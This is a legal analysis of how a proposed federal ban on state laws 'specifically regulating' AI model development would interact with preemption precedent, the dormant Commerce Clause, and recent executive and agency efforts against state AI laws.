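Section 121 would not let a state defend a law that singles out AI by showing a good reason for it, however dangerous frontier models prove to be. By contrast, a law that singles out a church or a newspaper can survive if the government justifies it, and TikTok's special characteristics provided much of the justification when Congress singled it out.

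*Concepcion*, by contrast, would displace too much. The Court read the Arbitration Act as a statute that promotes arbitration, which helps explain why a rule covering all consumer contracts could violate it. A general law on chemical hazards or working hours might also burden AI developers heavily, but the word "specifically" fits that effect poorly. A judge worried about disguised AI rules could turn to a closer precedent, *Gade*, where the Court looked past Illinois's stated purpose to what its licensing laws regulated. The signs from *Lukumi* and *Minneapolis Star* could serve as evidence of what a law regulates.

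The religion cases have also become stricter since 1993 about which laws count as neutral and generally applicable. In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021), five justices held that a law fails that test if it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. California had limited gatherings in homes, including for prayer, to three households while letting shops and hair salons serve more people. If a judge read the savings provision that way, a state law could lose its protection because of a single exemption for a comparable activity. That could threaten even state privacy statutes, which Trahan's office expects the draft to keep, because they often exempt small businesses, banks or hospitals.

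## The Commerce Clause and state laws with effects in other states

Most of the tests so far begin with a federal statute. Congress has not passed one that displaces state AI laws, but the Constitution restricts the states even where Congress has not acted. It gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", and the Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce, a rule lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. Until Congress enacts a ban, this rule is the main constitutional argument for a company that objects to a state AI law's cost rather than its effect on speech.

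### Trade between states, whatever the technology

Under the Commerce Clause, courts almost always strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state business. Michigan let its own wineries ship wine directly to customers but barred out-of-state wineries from doing so, and it lost in *Granholm v. Heald* (2005).

Courts apply a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to laws that treat everyone alike. Such a law survives unless its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would advertise Arizona. The grower already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a $200,000 plant to comply. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

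Neither test depends on whether a law singles out a technology. Courts compare how the law treats in-state and out-of-state businesses, not how it treats different kinds of products. The training rule names only AI training, but that does not matter under the Commerce Clause as long as the state treats a Texas developer the same as its own developers.

Congress can also permit states to burden interstate trade, but the Supreme Court requires it to say so in unmistakably clear words. The savings provisions in section 121 would probably not be clear enough, because they limit only that section. A state rule that they saved from the ban would still have to satisfy the Commerce Clause.

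### The internet as a "national preserve"

In the 1990s it looked as if this doctrine might stop states from regulating the internet at all. New York had made it a crime, with up to four years in prison, to send minors sexual material by computer. Libraries, booksellers and an artists' website sued, and in *American Libraries Ass'n v. Pataki* (1997) a federal judge in Manhattan, Loretta Preska, blocked the law. She found that New York was regulating conduct wholly outside the state and that the burden on interstate commerce exceeded the local benefit. She also compared the internet to a highway or a railroad and concluded that, like the railroads, it needed uniform rules, so it had to be a "national preserve" where only Congress could legislate.

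Her reasoning depended on how the internet worked in 1997. The owner of a website could not tell where visitors were or keep New Yorkers out, so an artist in California who showed a picture to a buyer in Oregon risked prosecution in New York. The statute's defences covered efforts to screen out minors but not efforts to screen out New Yorkers.

Two law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, replied in 2001 that this argument "threatens to invalidate nearly every state regulation of Internet communications" (quoted in Denning's 2023 article *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). Washington's highest court relied on the professors the same year when it upheld the state's law on deceptive email. The defendant, Jason Heckel, lived in Oregon and sent up to a million messages a week to sell a booklet. He used subject lines such as "Did I get the right e-mail address?" and routed messages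 through other people's domain names without permission.

The trial judge had dismissed Washington's suit because spammers would have to work out which recipients lived in the state. In *State v. Heckel*, Justice Owens (2001) wrote that the judge should have considered the burden of complying with the law. Only spammers who wanted to keep deceiving people in other states would need to sort addresses. The law required only truthfulness, which helped commerce and did not burden it. Seventeen other states regulated commercial email, and some added requirements such as a label in the subject line, but a sender could obey all of these laws at once. Owens distinguished *Pataki* because Washington's law covered only messages sent from the state or aimed at people the sender had reason to know lived there.

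In *Gordon v. Virtumundo*, the court held that CAN-SPAM preempted part of the same state statute. Even if a state law survives a Commerce Clause challenge, Congress can preempt it with a later statute.

### Pigs, farms and the national market

In 2018 California voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of whole pork from pigs whose mothers were confined so tightly that they could not lie down, stand up or turn around. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Two farm groups sued, and the Supreme Court decided their case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, in 2023.

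California imports almost all the pork it eats, so out-of-state companies would at first bear most of the cost. Californians eat only about 13 percent of the pork the country produces, but packers sell the parts of a single pig in many states, so the groups alleged that nearly all farmers would have to comply. They estimated that the rule would raise production costs by 9.2 percent. Chief Justice Roberts put the initial cost at between $290 million and $348 million, or about $13 a pig.

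The groups accepted that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that earlier cases imposed an almost automatic ban on state laws with the practical effect of controlling commerce outside the state. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found no such ban. The earlier cases had concerned price laws that protected local sellers. In a 1935 case, New York had stopped dealers from selling milk bought in Vermont for less than New York's minimum price. Gorsuch pointed out that "many (maybe most) state laws" influence behaviour in other states. All nine justices rejected the automatic ban, which removed the first of *Pataki*'s three grounds in the broad form Preska had given it.

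California had lost *National Meat* eleven years earlier over another ban on selling pork, because a federal statute reserved the regulation of slaughterhouse operations to the federal government. No federal statute did the same for raising pigs.

The justices split over *Pike* balancing. The farm groups had to persuade them both that the complaint showed a substantial burden on interstate commerce and that a judge could weigh such a burden against the voters' moral and health aims.

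| Justices | Did the complaint show a substantial burden? | Could a court weigh it against those aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices found a substantial burden, and six thought a court could weigh that burden against the law's benefits, but only four accepted both points, so the farm groups lost. Even those four would only have sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider.

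A lower court must work out which of these opinions binds it. Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that the binding opinion is the one by Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan, because it rests on the narrowest ground. Those four relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court let Maryland ban oil producers from running petrol stations, even though the ban forced national companies to reorganise or leave. The Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred way of organising its business. On this reading, a challenger must show more than that a state law makes a national business more expensive to run. Denning, however, stresses that a solid majority of the Court still regards balancing as part of the law.

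### Lower courts since *Ross*

The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had reached the same result in the pork case two years before the Supreme Court did. Judge Ikuta (2021), in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, wrote that a state may make producers elsewhere meet burdensome conditions before selling to its residents, but may not directly regulate a transaction wholly outside its borders. Two California laws had broken that limit. One required a 5 percent royalty for the artist when a Californian sold art in another state, and the other governed how companies disposed of medical waste in Kentucky and Indiana. After the Supreme Court ruled, the Ninth Circuit dismissed a second pork challenge in *Iowa Pork Producers Association v. Rob Bonta* (2024), an unpublished ruling that sets no precedent.

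The limit on regulating transactions outside a state still seems to apply after *Ross*. In *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025), the Eighth Circuit left in place an order against a Minnesota law on excessive price increases for generic drugs. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside Minnesota, so the state was controlling the price of sales made elsewhere.

Courts have had fewer chances to apply *Ross* to online and AI laws, because companies that challenge those laws have relied mostly on free speech, as xAI did in Minnesota. xAI also challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data, arguing that the state was compelling speech and taking trade secrets. The district judge refused to block the law and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Maryland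 Tax Court's Commerce Clause ruling on a digital advertising tax offers little guidance on AI safety rules, because a tax whose rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue raises problems that a safety rule does not.

The nearest appellate precedent for online services dates from 2019, when the Santa Monica rental ordinance that survived section 230 in *HomeAway* also survived a Commerce Clause challenge. Visitors or hosts from other states took part in 95 percent of the city's vacation rentals, but the ordinance penalised only conduct in Santa Monica.

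### A frontier law and a company that trains elsewhere

Suppose New York requires developers of the largest models to file a safety plan and admit an auditor, and a company trains its model in Texas. The company would probably fail to show discrimination. If New York has few frontier developers, nearly all the cost falls on outsiders, but Maryland's law in *Exxon* also burdened only interstate companies. The result would change if New York waived the safety plan for models trained in its own data centres, which would resemble Michigan's treatment of wine.

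The word "nobody" in the training rule has no territorial limit, so read literally the rule covers a Texas company that trains in Texas and never offers its model in New York. The Ninth Circuit rejected that kind of control over outside conduct in the cases on art and medical waste. A state can avoid the problem by binding only companies that offer a model to its residents, and the conditions it attaches to the offer may then concern work done elsewhere. California's proposed pork regulations required farms in other states to hold a certificate, keep records and admit inspectors, and Ikuta saw no difficulty in that. A safety plan and an audit are conditions of the same kind.

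The timing of the duty also matters. If New York requires the plan before training starts, it regulates a company that may not yet have decided to sell there. A rule that takes effect when the company makes its offer is safer under the Commerce Clause, and would also be safer under section 121.

The company's better argument is about the national market. Roberts thought it important in *Ross* that farmers might have to comply even if they did not want to sell in California. An AI developer can argue that its position is worse, because a farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens, but a company that trains one model for the whole country cannot give New Yorkers different learned parameters without further training. The strictest state would then set the rule for everyone, as Judge Wilkinson feared in *Omega*.

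The main reply comes from *Ross*, where four justices wrote that pork producers could comply everywhere, keep a separate supply for California or leave its market. A developer has the same three choices, and offering a separate version for one state is often easier online than keeping a separate supply of pork. Goldsmith and Volokh point out that companies already identify where users are for advertising, pricing and legal compliance. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit rejected CNN's Commerce Clause objection to a California rule on captions for online video because CNN could show the captions only to Californians. xAI likewise switched off nudification for users in Minnesota.

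The reply is strongest for reporting duties. A safety plan costs far less than rebuilding barns, and a company can usually write one plan that satisfies several states. Under *Heckel*, a state law is not inconsistent with another state's law merely because it adds duties. Ikuta required a conflict between state laws to be "actual and imminent", and thought national uniformity was needed largely in taxation and interstate transport. Two frontier laws would conflict in that sense if one state ordered developers to delete certain training data and another ordered them to keep it for auditors.

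A rule that a company could satisfy only by retraining, such as the version of the sale rule that tests the bare model, is more vulnerable to challenge because it would impose a much larger cost and a filter for one state would not help. However, Proposition 12 also forced changes in production, and the company could still withdraw the model from that state. A judge who did weigh costs and benefits would have to find that the cost clearly exceeded the value of keeping weapons instructions from the public. Few judges would want to do that based on a company's compliance budget.

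*Pataki* applies more strongly when a developer publishes a model's learned parameters for anyone to download. The developer can refuse downloads from New York, but it can't control copies that other people pass on. Goldsmith and Volokh limit their argument to state laws that excuse companies for making reasonable efforts to keep forbidden content out of the state. A frontier law with that defence would be much easier to uphold against such a developer. Without it, the developer would be in roughly the same position as the Californian artist in 1997, unable to keep its work out of the state.

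The care rule needs no such drafting. Companies already answer under local negligence law for injuries their products cause in a state. But under the Due Process Clause, a jury may not punish a company for sales in other states that were lawful there. The Supreme Court held this in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), where Alabama jurors had counted a carmaker's sales across the country. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Justice Kavanaugh suggested in *Ross* that other parts of the Constitution, including the Full Faith and Credit Clause, might also restrict laws like Proposition 12.

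Gorsuch suggested instead that industries that find state rules disruptive ask Congress to preempt them. The AI industry has asked, and the bills have failed or stalled. Since late 2025 the Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without Congress.

### The executive order and the Colorado suit

President Trump criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* describes. The order directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer law displaces state laws that require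 changes to "truthful outputs". Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The task force has the authority to sue because the Justice Department can always ask a court to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground to do so. In the order, Trump listed unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce as one such ground. The department did not use it in its first case.

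That case concerned Colorado's AI Act, which aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used in sensitive decisions. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing, among other things, that the law burdened interstate commerce by regulating companies outside Colorado, that key provisions were too vague, and that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause. On 24 April the department moved to join the suit, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

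The Justice Department relied on equal protection alone. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. That argument would not work against a state that required safety plans or weapons tests, since neither involves treating people differently by race or sex. xAI made the Commerce Clause claim, which would also have applied to frontier laws.

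The court did not rule on the claim in the spring. Colorado agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI until the court decided a request for a preliminary injunction, and xAI agreed not to make that request until the attorney general finished writing rules, Jenner & Block reported. The legislature then replaced the Act with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Repeal normally leaves a court with nothing to decide about the old law. The administration got rid of a statute it disliked by putting pressure on legislators, but it gained no precedent to use against other states.

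### Why an order or an agency's opinion is not enough

An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause covers only the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can bind states only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had directed state courts to follow an international judgment about foreign prisoners who had not been told of their right to contact their consulates. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas because Congress had not made the judgment binding in domestic law.

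Federal agencies can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority that Congress has given them. The leading example involves net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies must not block or slow the websites they carry. The FCC imposed net neutrality rules in 2015 and repealed them in an order released in 2018, by reclassifying broadband as a service over which the agency had little power. The order also barred states from adopting the repealed rules or stricter ones.

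In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld most of the FCC's repeal of its net neutrality rules but struck down the ban on state rules by two votes to one. The court wrote that where the agency has no authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". The FCC could not give up its authority over broadband and then use that authority to stop the states. Companies could still argue that a particular state rule conflicted with federal law, but California's net neutrality statute survived such a challenge in the Ninth Circuit in 2022.

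The FCC's position on AI is weaker than it was on broadband, which the agency had regulated before. In 2025 it asked whether state AI laws might effectively prohibit companies from providing telephone-type services, a problem a federal statute does let it address. Twenty-three state attorneys general from both parties replied that a ruling against state AI laws would exceed the FCC's authority, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. A requirement to file a safety plan does not stop anyone from carrying calls. To preempt state frontier laws with its own disclosure standard, the FCC would have to find a statute that lets it regulate AI developers.

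The FTC has broader powers because Section 5 of its governing statute forbids deceptive business practices in most industries. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement about companies that steer AI outputs towards undisclosed ideological aims, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). The FTC gave Colorado's Act as an example of a state law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs, and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed the Act, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

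Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even supporters of preemption doubted the proposal would work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued that the FTC had no authority to preempt state laws and had not shown how obeying a state law could deceive anyone (EPIC (2026)). Other critics called the plan unconstitutional regulation of speech, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI 'Ideological Bias' Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026).

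The privacy group's second objection concerns the central issue in conflict preemption. The FTC's complaint is about aims that a company does not disclose, so a company could satisfy both governments by obeying a state law and telling its users that it does. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement, in the introduction to a rule, that federal drug labelling displaced state suits over inadequate warnings. The Court upheld the verdict for a musician who had lost her arm after an injection.

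If a court did accept the FTC's theory, the sale rule would be more vulnerable than the training rule, because a filter that blocks accurate instructions for making a nerve agent alters a truthful output, while filing a safety plan doesn't change what a model produces. A state could reduce the risk by letting companies comply with a chatbot that openly refuses to answer, since an open refusal deceives nobody.

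## What "specifically regulating" model development would mean in court

Commentators disagree about how much state law section 121 would displace. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the draft Act's federal safety duties but thought its "sweeping" preemption would make the bill, as written, do more harm than good. The newsletter Out of Control replied that the preemption is "extremely narrow". They differ over which activities count as developing a model and how directly a state law must address those activities to "specifically" regulate them.

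### Bullock's argument

Bullock argues that because the phrase "specifically regulating" is new, and is narrower than "relating to" but broader than CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", a court could look beyond a state law's text to what the law does in practice. He notes that courts have done this under four other federal statutes, on appliances, vehicle emissions, meat inspection and trucking, to stop states from avoiding a ban through careful wording.

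He concludes that section 121 would probably displace a state law that "functions primarily to regulate development", or one that companies can realistically obey only by changing how they develop models, even if the state presents it as a rule on deployment. He accepts that the savings provision for activities after deployment, and the fairly narrow trigger words, would protect some laws that affect development without targeting it.

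His starting point is correct but matters less than it seems to. The Supreme Court combined "specifically" with "regulates" in *Gade*, and in *Pilot Life* it required a law to be "specifically directed toward" an industry. Both phrases came from the Court rather than a statute, so a judge could not presume that Congress had borrowed settled statutory language. But any judge interpreting section 121 would read both cases, and in both the Court used "specifically" to separate laws aimed at a particular subject from general ones.

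It is less certain how much more section 121 covers than CAN-SPAM's wording would. In *Barnett Bank* the Court took "specifically" to mean explicitly, and on that view the difference is small. *Gade* supports Bullock, because the Court there looked past Illinois's stated purpose for its licensing laws. *Gade* is also the closer precedent, since it concerned which state laws must give way, while *Barnett Bank* concerned which federal statutes could override state insurance law.

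He admits that the four statutes he relies on have broader wording than section 121. He wrote within days of the government's 12 June order restricting Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and his evidence has weakened since. At the end of June the Second Circuit upheld New York's limits on gas appliances, and two days later the Ninth Circuit upheld a zero-emission rule for water heaters. Both courts were interpreting the appliance statute, whose trigger word is "concerning". If a ban on using a product can survive under that broader word, a rule on AI services has a better chance under "specifically regulating".

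His conclusion offers two alternative tests, and the cases support one better than the other. *Gade* is good authority for displacing a law whose main function is to regulate development. The other test is whether a company can comply without changing development. That test did not decide *Virginia Uranium* or the New York gas case, where the courts upheld state laws that left the companies no lawful way to do what they wanted.

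### The missing word

Out of Control argues that Bullock is wrong to write about "AI development" when the ban covers the development of an AI *model*. The word "model" appears in the section's heading, its findings and its operative clause. In the definition of development, "model" always follows "artificial intelligence".

The distinction between models and systems narrows the ban, according to the newsletter. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies release perhaps dozens of significant models a year. Multinationals, hobbyists and everyone in between build hundreds of thousands or millions of AI systems annually. The distinction is easy to miss because many state laws refer only to "developers", who build AI software, and "deployers", who use it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a rented model is a developer under such a law. Under the draft Act,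 however, the firm has not developed a model, and its work comes after another company's model has been deployed.

The savings provision supports this reading because it protects state rules on offering or using systems, products and services that incorporate a model. In the author's view, a legislature that regulates those activities is following the federal scheme rather than evading it.

Out of Control concedes that Bullock's account of the functional test "could be entirely correct and still not matter much", because few state laws have the effect of regulating model development. The reply names some that do: the state frontier laws, the parts of a California statute that require documentation of training data, and a California privacy regulation on training automated decision tools. Out of Control also doubts that a law on AI systems would be displaced because companies can obey it only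 by changing a model, but it cites no case for this.

The reply is right about the word "model". Bullock quotes the full definition but gives no reason to treat building a chatbot as model development. The reply's numbers are less helpful, because the ban covers "any" model and fine-tuning counts as development. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, describes the ban as one on state regulation of frontier models. That would fit the newsletter's estimate of a few dozen a year, but the clause isn't limited to frontier models. A company that fine-tunes a small model to sort its customers' emails is also developing a model.

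Even if the reserved activity is narrow, a judge still has to decide how close a state law must come to it. The reply mostly avoids this question by arguing that chatbot operators can meet child-safety duties without changing any model, for example with disclosures and parental controls. If they can, those laws would also survive Bullock's test, so much of the dispute is over that engineering question.

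### Safety work that happens in training

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigned against the draft Act's preemption clause, takes the opposite view of the engineering. ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* says that the developer controls the training data and the learned parameters, and that the business putting the model into an app has access to neither. On this account, all the core safety work happens in training. A state law against chatbots that encourage self-harm, or tools that copy a singer's voice, therefore regulates development whatever the state calls it, and the draft Act's distinction between development and deployment does not hold.

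Companies can comply with some state AI laws without changing the underlying model. When Minnesota banned nudification, xAI switched the feature off for users in the state, and a company that rents its model can filter answers or change suppliers. The argument that compliance requires changing the model is stronger for discrimination laws. A filter can block instructions for making a poison because the dangerous text is recognisable, but a biased score for a job applicant looks like any other score. Federal law also forbids employers to correct the bias by adjusting employment test results by race.

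Even then, ARI has shown only that some state laws put pressure on training. Whether such pressure counts as regulating development is the point in dispute, and the cases on uranium and gas stoves suggest that it often does not. (If section 121 became law, a developer might want to quote ARI's paper against the states. It would gain little, because courts give small weight to what a bill's opponents predicted.)

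ARI's point about evidence is harder to answer. Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so its training records may be the only proof that it treats women worse than men. A state law requiring developers to keep or publish those records would regulate development under nearly any interpretation. Someone who sued under ordinary law could still demand the records as evidence, but only if the developer had kept them.

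The Future of Privacy Forum expects the clause to affect the frontier laws most and is uncertain about much of the rest. It notes that many state laws put duties on both developers and deployers, or require documents and risk assessments before release for systems that employers will later use. It suggests the outcome would depend on how courts characterise particular laws and their requirements. The law firm DLA Piper is more confident, and expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to be unaffected even though it calls the definition of development broad.

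### Three readings of the phrase

The dispute leaves a judge with three possible meanings for "specifically regulating".

- On the narrow reading, section 121 displaces a state law only if its text imposes a duty about model development, such as a duty on how to train a model or when to test it before release.
- On the middle reading, it displaces a law whose main function is to regulate those activities, judged by what the law requires and of whom, however the state has worded it.
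- On the broad reading, it also displaces a law with some other main function if companies cannot in practice comply without changing how they develop a model.

*Out of Control* is closest to the narrow reading, though most of its argument would also work under the middle one. Bullock's conclusion combines the middle and broad readings, and ARI's objection depends on the broad one.

The readings give different results for the rules used so far. The table leaves out the savings provisions, which could preserve some rules it marks as displaced.

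| State rule | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rule | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| Sale rule that tests the bare model | Uncertain | Probably displaced | Displaced |
| Sale rule that tests the finished service, where a filter is enough | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Sale rule that tests the finished service, where only retraining is enough | Stands | Probably stands | Displaced |
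| Computing rule (a safety plan from any firm with very high computing costs) | Stands | Depends on which firms it covers and what the plan must contain | Depends on what the plan must contain |
| Care rule, after a verdict that a developer should have filtered its training data | Stands | Stands | Displaced |

The readings also treat disclosure duties differently. A developer can publish a summary of its training data without changing the training, so the broad reading's compliance test would not by itself bring a law requiring that summary under the ban. The law's text would, if a duty to report on an activity counts as regulating it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists California's statute on training-data summaries among the laws the draft would displace, which implies that it counts such a duty as regulation.

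The middle reading leaves unclear whether a court should judge a whole statute or each of its sections. Suppose a state's privacy statute has 40 sections, one of them on the use of personal data in training. The statute's main function is to protect privacy, but that section's main function is to regulate training. Section 121 bans "any" law or regulation and does not add "to the extent that" it regulates development. A court would probably still go section by section, since judges usually strike out only the part of a state law that federal law displaces. Trahan's office seems to expect this too, because it describes another California statute as only partly preempted.

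### What the text favours

The word "specifically" provides the best textual argument against the broad reading. If a state law regulated development whenever it forced a change in training, the clause would mean the same thing without that word. The word is less useful for choosing between the narrow and middle readings, because *Barnett* supports the narrow one and *Gade* supports the middle one.

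A developer would stress the word "any", which applies to both the state laws and the AI models. It widens the ban to cover small models, fine-tuned models and perhaps the models inside safety filters, but it doesn't affect how directly a state law must regulate those models.

The findings give the purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, which fits the middle reading well. A legislature can target an activity without naming it, as Hialeah's ordinances targeted Santeria, and a law can burden an activity without targeting it. In a passage DLA Piper quotes, the findings also refer to letting the federal government "establish testing, evaluation, and oversight frameworks". A state's own test for unreleased models would interfere with that aim far more than a rule on chatbot age checks would. But courts do not let a statement of purpose override the operative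 words.

The draft defines a model as a set of learned parameters, which keeps AI systems out of the reserved subject. But it counts evaluation before deployment as development, which brings in some rules that seem to be about sales. The list of development activities also begins with "including", so a judge could add others, such as collecting training data.

The savings provisions are the biggest problem for the broad reading. One of them protects rules on the "offering" and "use" of any service that incorporates a model. If a service could comply with such a rule only by having its model retrained, the broad reading would treat the rule as regulating development, even though the provision expressly protects it. A developer would have to argue that the provision excludes rules that affect what developers do before deployment, but it contains no such exception.

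The heading of section 121 uses the word "federalization", and according to Bullock a few commentators think the section would displace only the state frontier laws, which the draft Act would replace with federal duties. The sponsors' documents do not support that reading. Trahan's office uses "federalize" for the frontier laws and "preempt" for others, but Roll Call observed that the bill makes no such distinction. The office's list of preempted laws includes part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, which is hard to describe as regulating model development on the narrow reading. However, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who joined in releasing the draft, said that it preserves the ability of states and parents to protect children. A judge who starts from the plain wording, as *Franklin* requires, would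 give little weight to the evidence on either side.

The middle reading fits these clues best. It gives the word "specifically" some effect, matches "targeting" in the findings, and leaves the sale and use of AI systems to the states, as the savings provision says. It also addresses the evasion that worries Bullock, because a state could not protect a training rule by rewording it. The narrow reading is the next most likely, especially before a judge who thinks *Barnett* settled what "specifically" means.

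### Firms that fine-tune someone else's model

Suppose a hospital group downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on its patient records and uses it to suggest diagnoses. A state requires hospitals to remove patients' names from any data used to fine-tune a diagnostic model.

The hospital group is the developer of the fine-tuned version, and the state's rule is about fine-tuning, so the rule regulates development on all three readings. But the state can point to the savings provision, which protects laws that apply to "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model". The public model was deployed when its maker released it, and the hospital group fine-tuned it afterwards. Read literally, the provision covers that fine-tuning as an activity after the public model's deployment, even though it is also development of the hospital group's version.

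A court would probably reject the state's answer. The definitions treat the fine-tuned version as a separate model, and if the release of any earlier model were enough to end the ban's protection, a company would lose that protection whenever it developed a new version of its own released model. The state might do better under the other savings provision if its rule on patient names covered every use of medical records, including research and marketing, because the rule would then look like a law of general applicability.

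The state keeps more control over how the hospital group uses the finished tool. It could require a doctor to confirm every suggested diagnosis, since that rule governs use. It could also forbid the group to keep using a tool that makes too many errors, even if the obvious fix is more fine-tuning.

American Action Forum points out that the boundary is also hard to find at the companies that make the original models, because frontier systems keep changing after release through fine-tuning and updates. If each fine-tuned update is a new model, a chatbot company is always deploying one version while it develops the next, and a judge would have to apply section 121 to each version separately. A state rule requiring companies to fix a dangerous fault in a live chatbot within ten days would apply to the deployed version, and a company could often comply by adding a filter or withdrawing the product.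 A rule requiring every update to pass a test before release would regulate the development of the next version. Changes to filters, the product's standing instructions or the documents it can search would not count as development, because they do not change the model's learned parameters.

### Models that never leave the company

A state might want to regulate how a developer uses an unreleased model internally, for example by requiring human approval before the model changes the developer's security systems.

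The state would point out that section 121's definition of deployment omits the words "to a third party", which appear in both the draft Act's general definition and California's frontier law (as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack). Courts usually presume that such an omission within one statute is deliberate. If it is, development ends when the company's own staff can use the model, and the state's rule survives. The sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Trahan's office published, also helps the state somewhat because it refers to "both internal and external deployment decisions".

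The developer would answer that this conflicts with the definition of development, which includes evaluating a model "prior to deployment". Nobody can evaluate a model without using it, so if access by one engineer counted as deployment, hardly any evaluation would come before it. But the developer's reading has an odd result too, because a company that kept its strongest model for itself would be developing it for as long as the ban lasted, and no state could make a rule specifically about that model.

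The most sensible line is between testing the model and using it for other work. The draft's general definition, like California's, excludes access given for development or evaluation, and a judge could adopt that exclusion without adopting the words about third parties. Engineers who probe a model for weaknesses would then be developing it, while engineers who rely on it to run the company's servers would be using a deployed model. A state rule limited to deployed use would have a good chance of surviving. It would matter most for smaller companies, since the draft's federal duty to manage catastrophic risk binds only the large developers.

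The same line is also clear for the hospital group. The tool is deployed once the group's doctors use it on patients, even if the group never offers it to anyone else.

### How other wordings would settle the doubt

Congress could choose one of the three readings in a few words. "Expressly regulates", taken from CAN-SPAM, would probably produce the narrow reading, but it would also encourage states to write laws like the computing rule. A ban on laws "whose primary purpose or effect is to regulate" model development would produce the middle reading, although judges would still have to determine each law's primary purpose. A ban on any law that "requires a change in" the development of a model would produce the broad reading, but Congress would have to cut back the savings provision to match.

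The original version of the 2025 moratorium, quoted in Hung (2026), did not include the word "specifically" and covered AI systems as well as models, so a court would not have had to distinguish building a model from offering a service.

The wording closest to section 121 comes from Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) proposed a three-year "learning period" with a ban on certain state laws. It treats anyone who fine-tunes "or otherwise substantially modifies the weights or other parameters" of a model as the developer of the result. Section 121 uses almost the same words, so its drafters may well have worked from Ball's text.

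Ball's ban covers state laws that impose "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in four subjects: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Even in those subjects, it applies only "to the extent such obligations regulate model development, training, evaluation, or release". This wording would resolve several doubts about section 121. Because of "to the extent", a judge would assess each provision separately. A duty on a shop that rents a model would stand, even if it put heavy pressure on the model's maker, because the shop is not a developer. The exact point at which deployment begins would matter less because the ban also covers release.

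Ball also limits his savings clause, which preserves state laws on the use or deployment of AI "provided such laws do not impose obligations on developers" about development, training, evaluation or release. A developer would need these words to defeat the sale rule under section 121, and if the drafters did have Ball's text, they left them out. A court would not treat a private draft as evidence of what Congress meant, but the comparison shows how easily Congress could have written the limit.

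His wording has other problems. "New" has no date attached, so it is unclear whether a state law passed before the ban would survive. The list of subjects also produces an odd result for the three test rules, because states could keep dangerous models off the market but might not be able to require a safety plan. The sale rule would stand because a weapons test is not in any of the four subjects. The training rule asks only for a safety plan, but a duty to file one could count as a disclosure mandate, which the ban covers.

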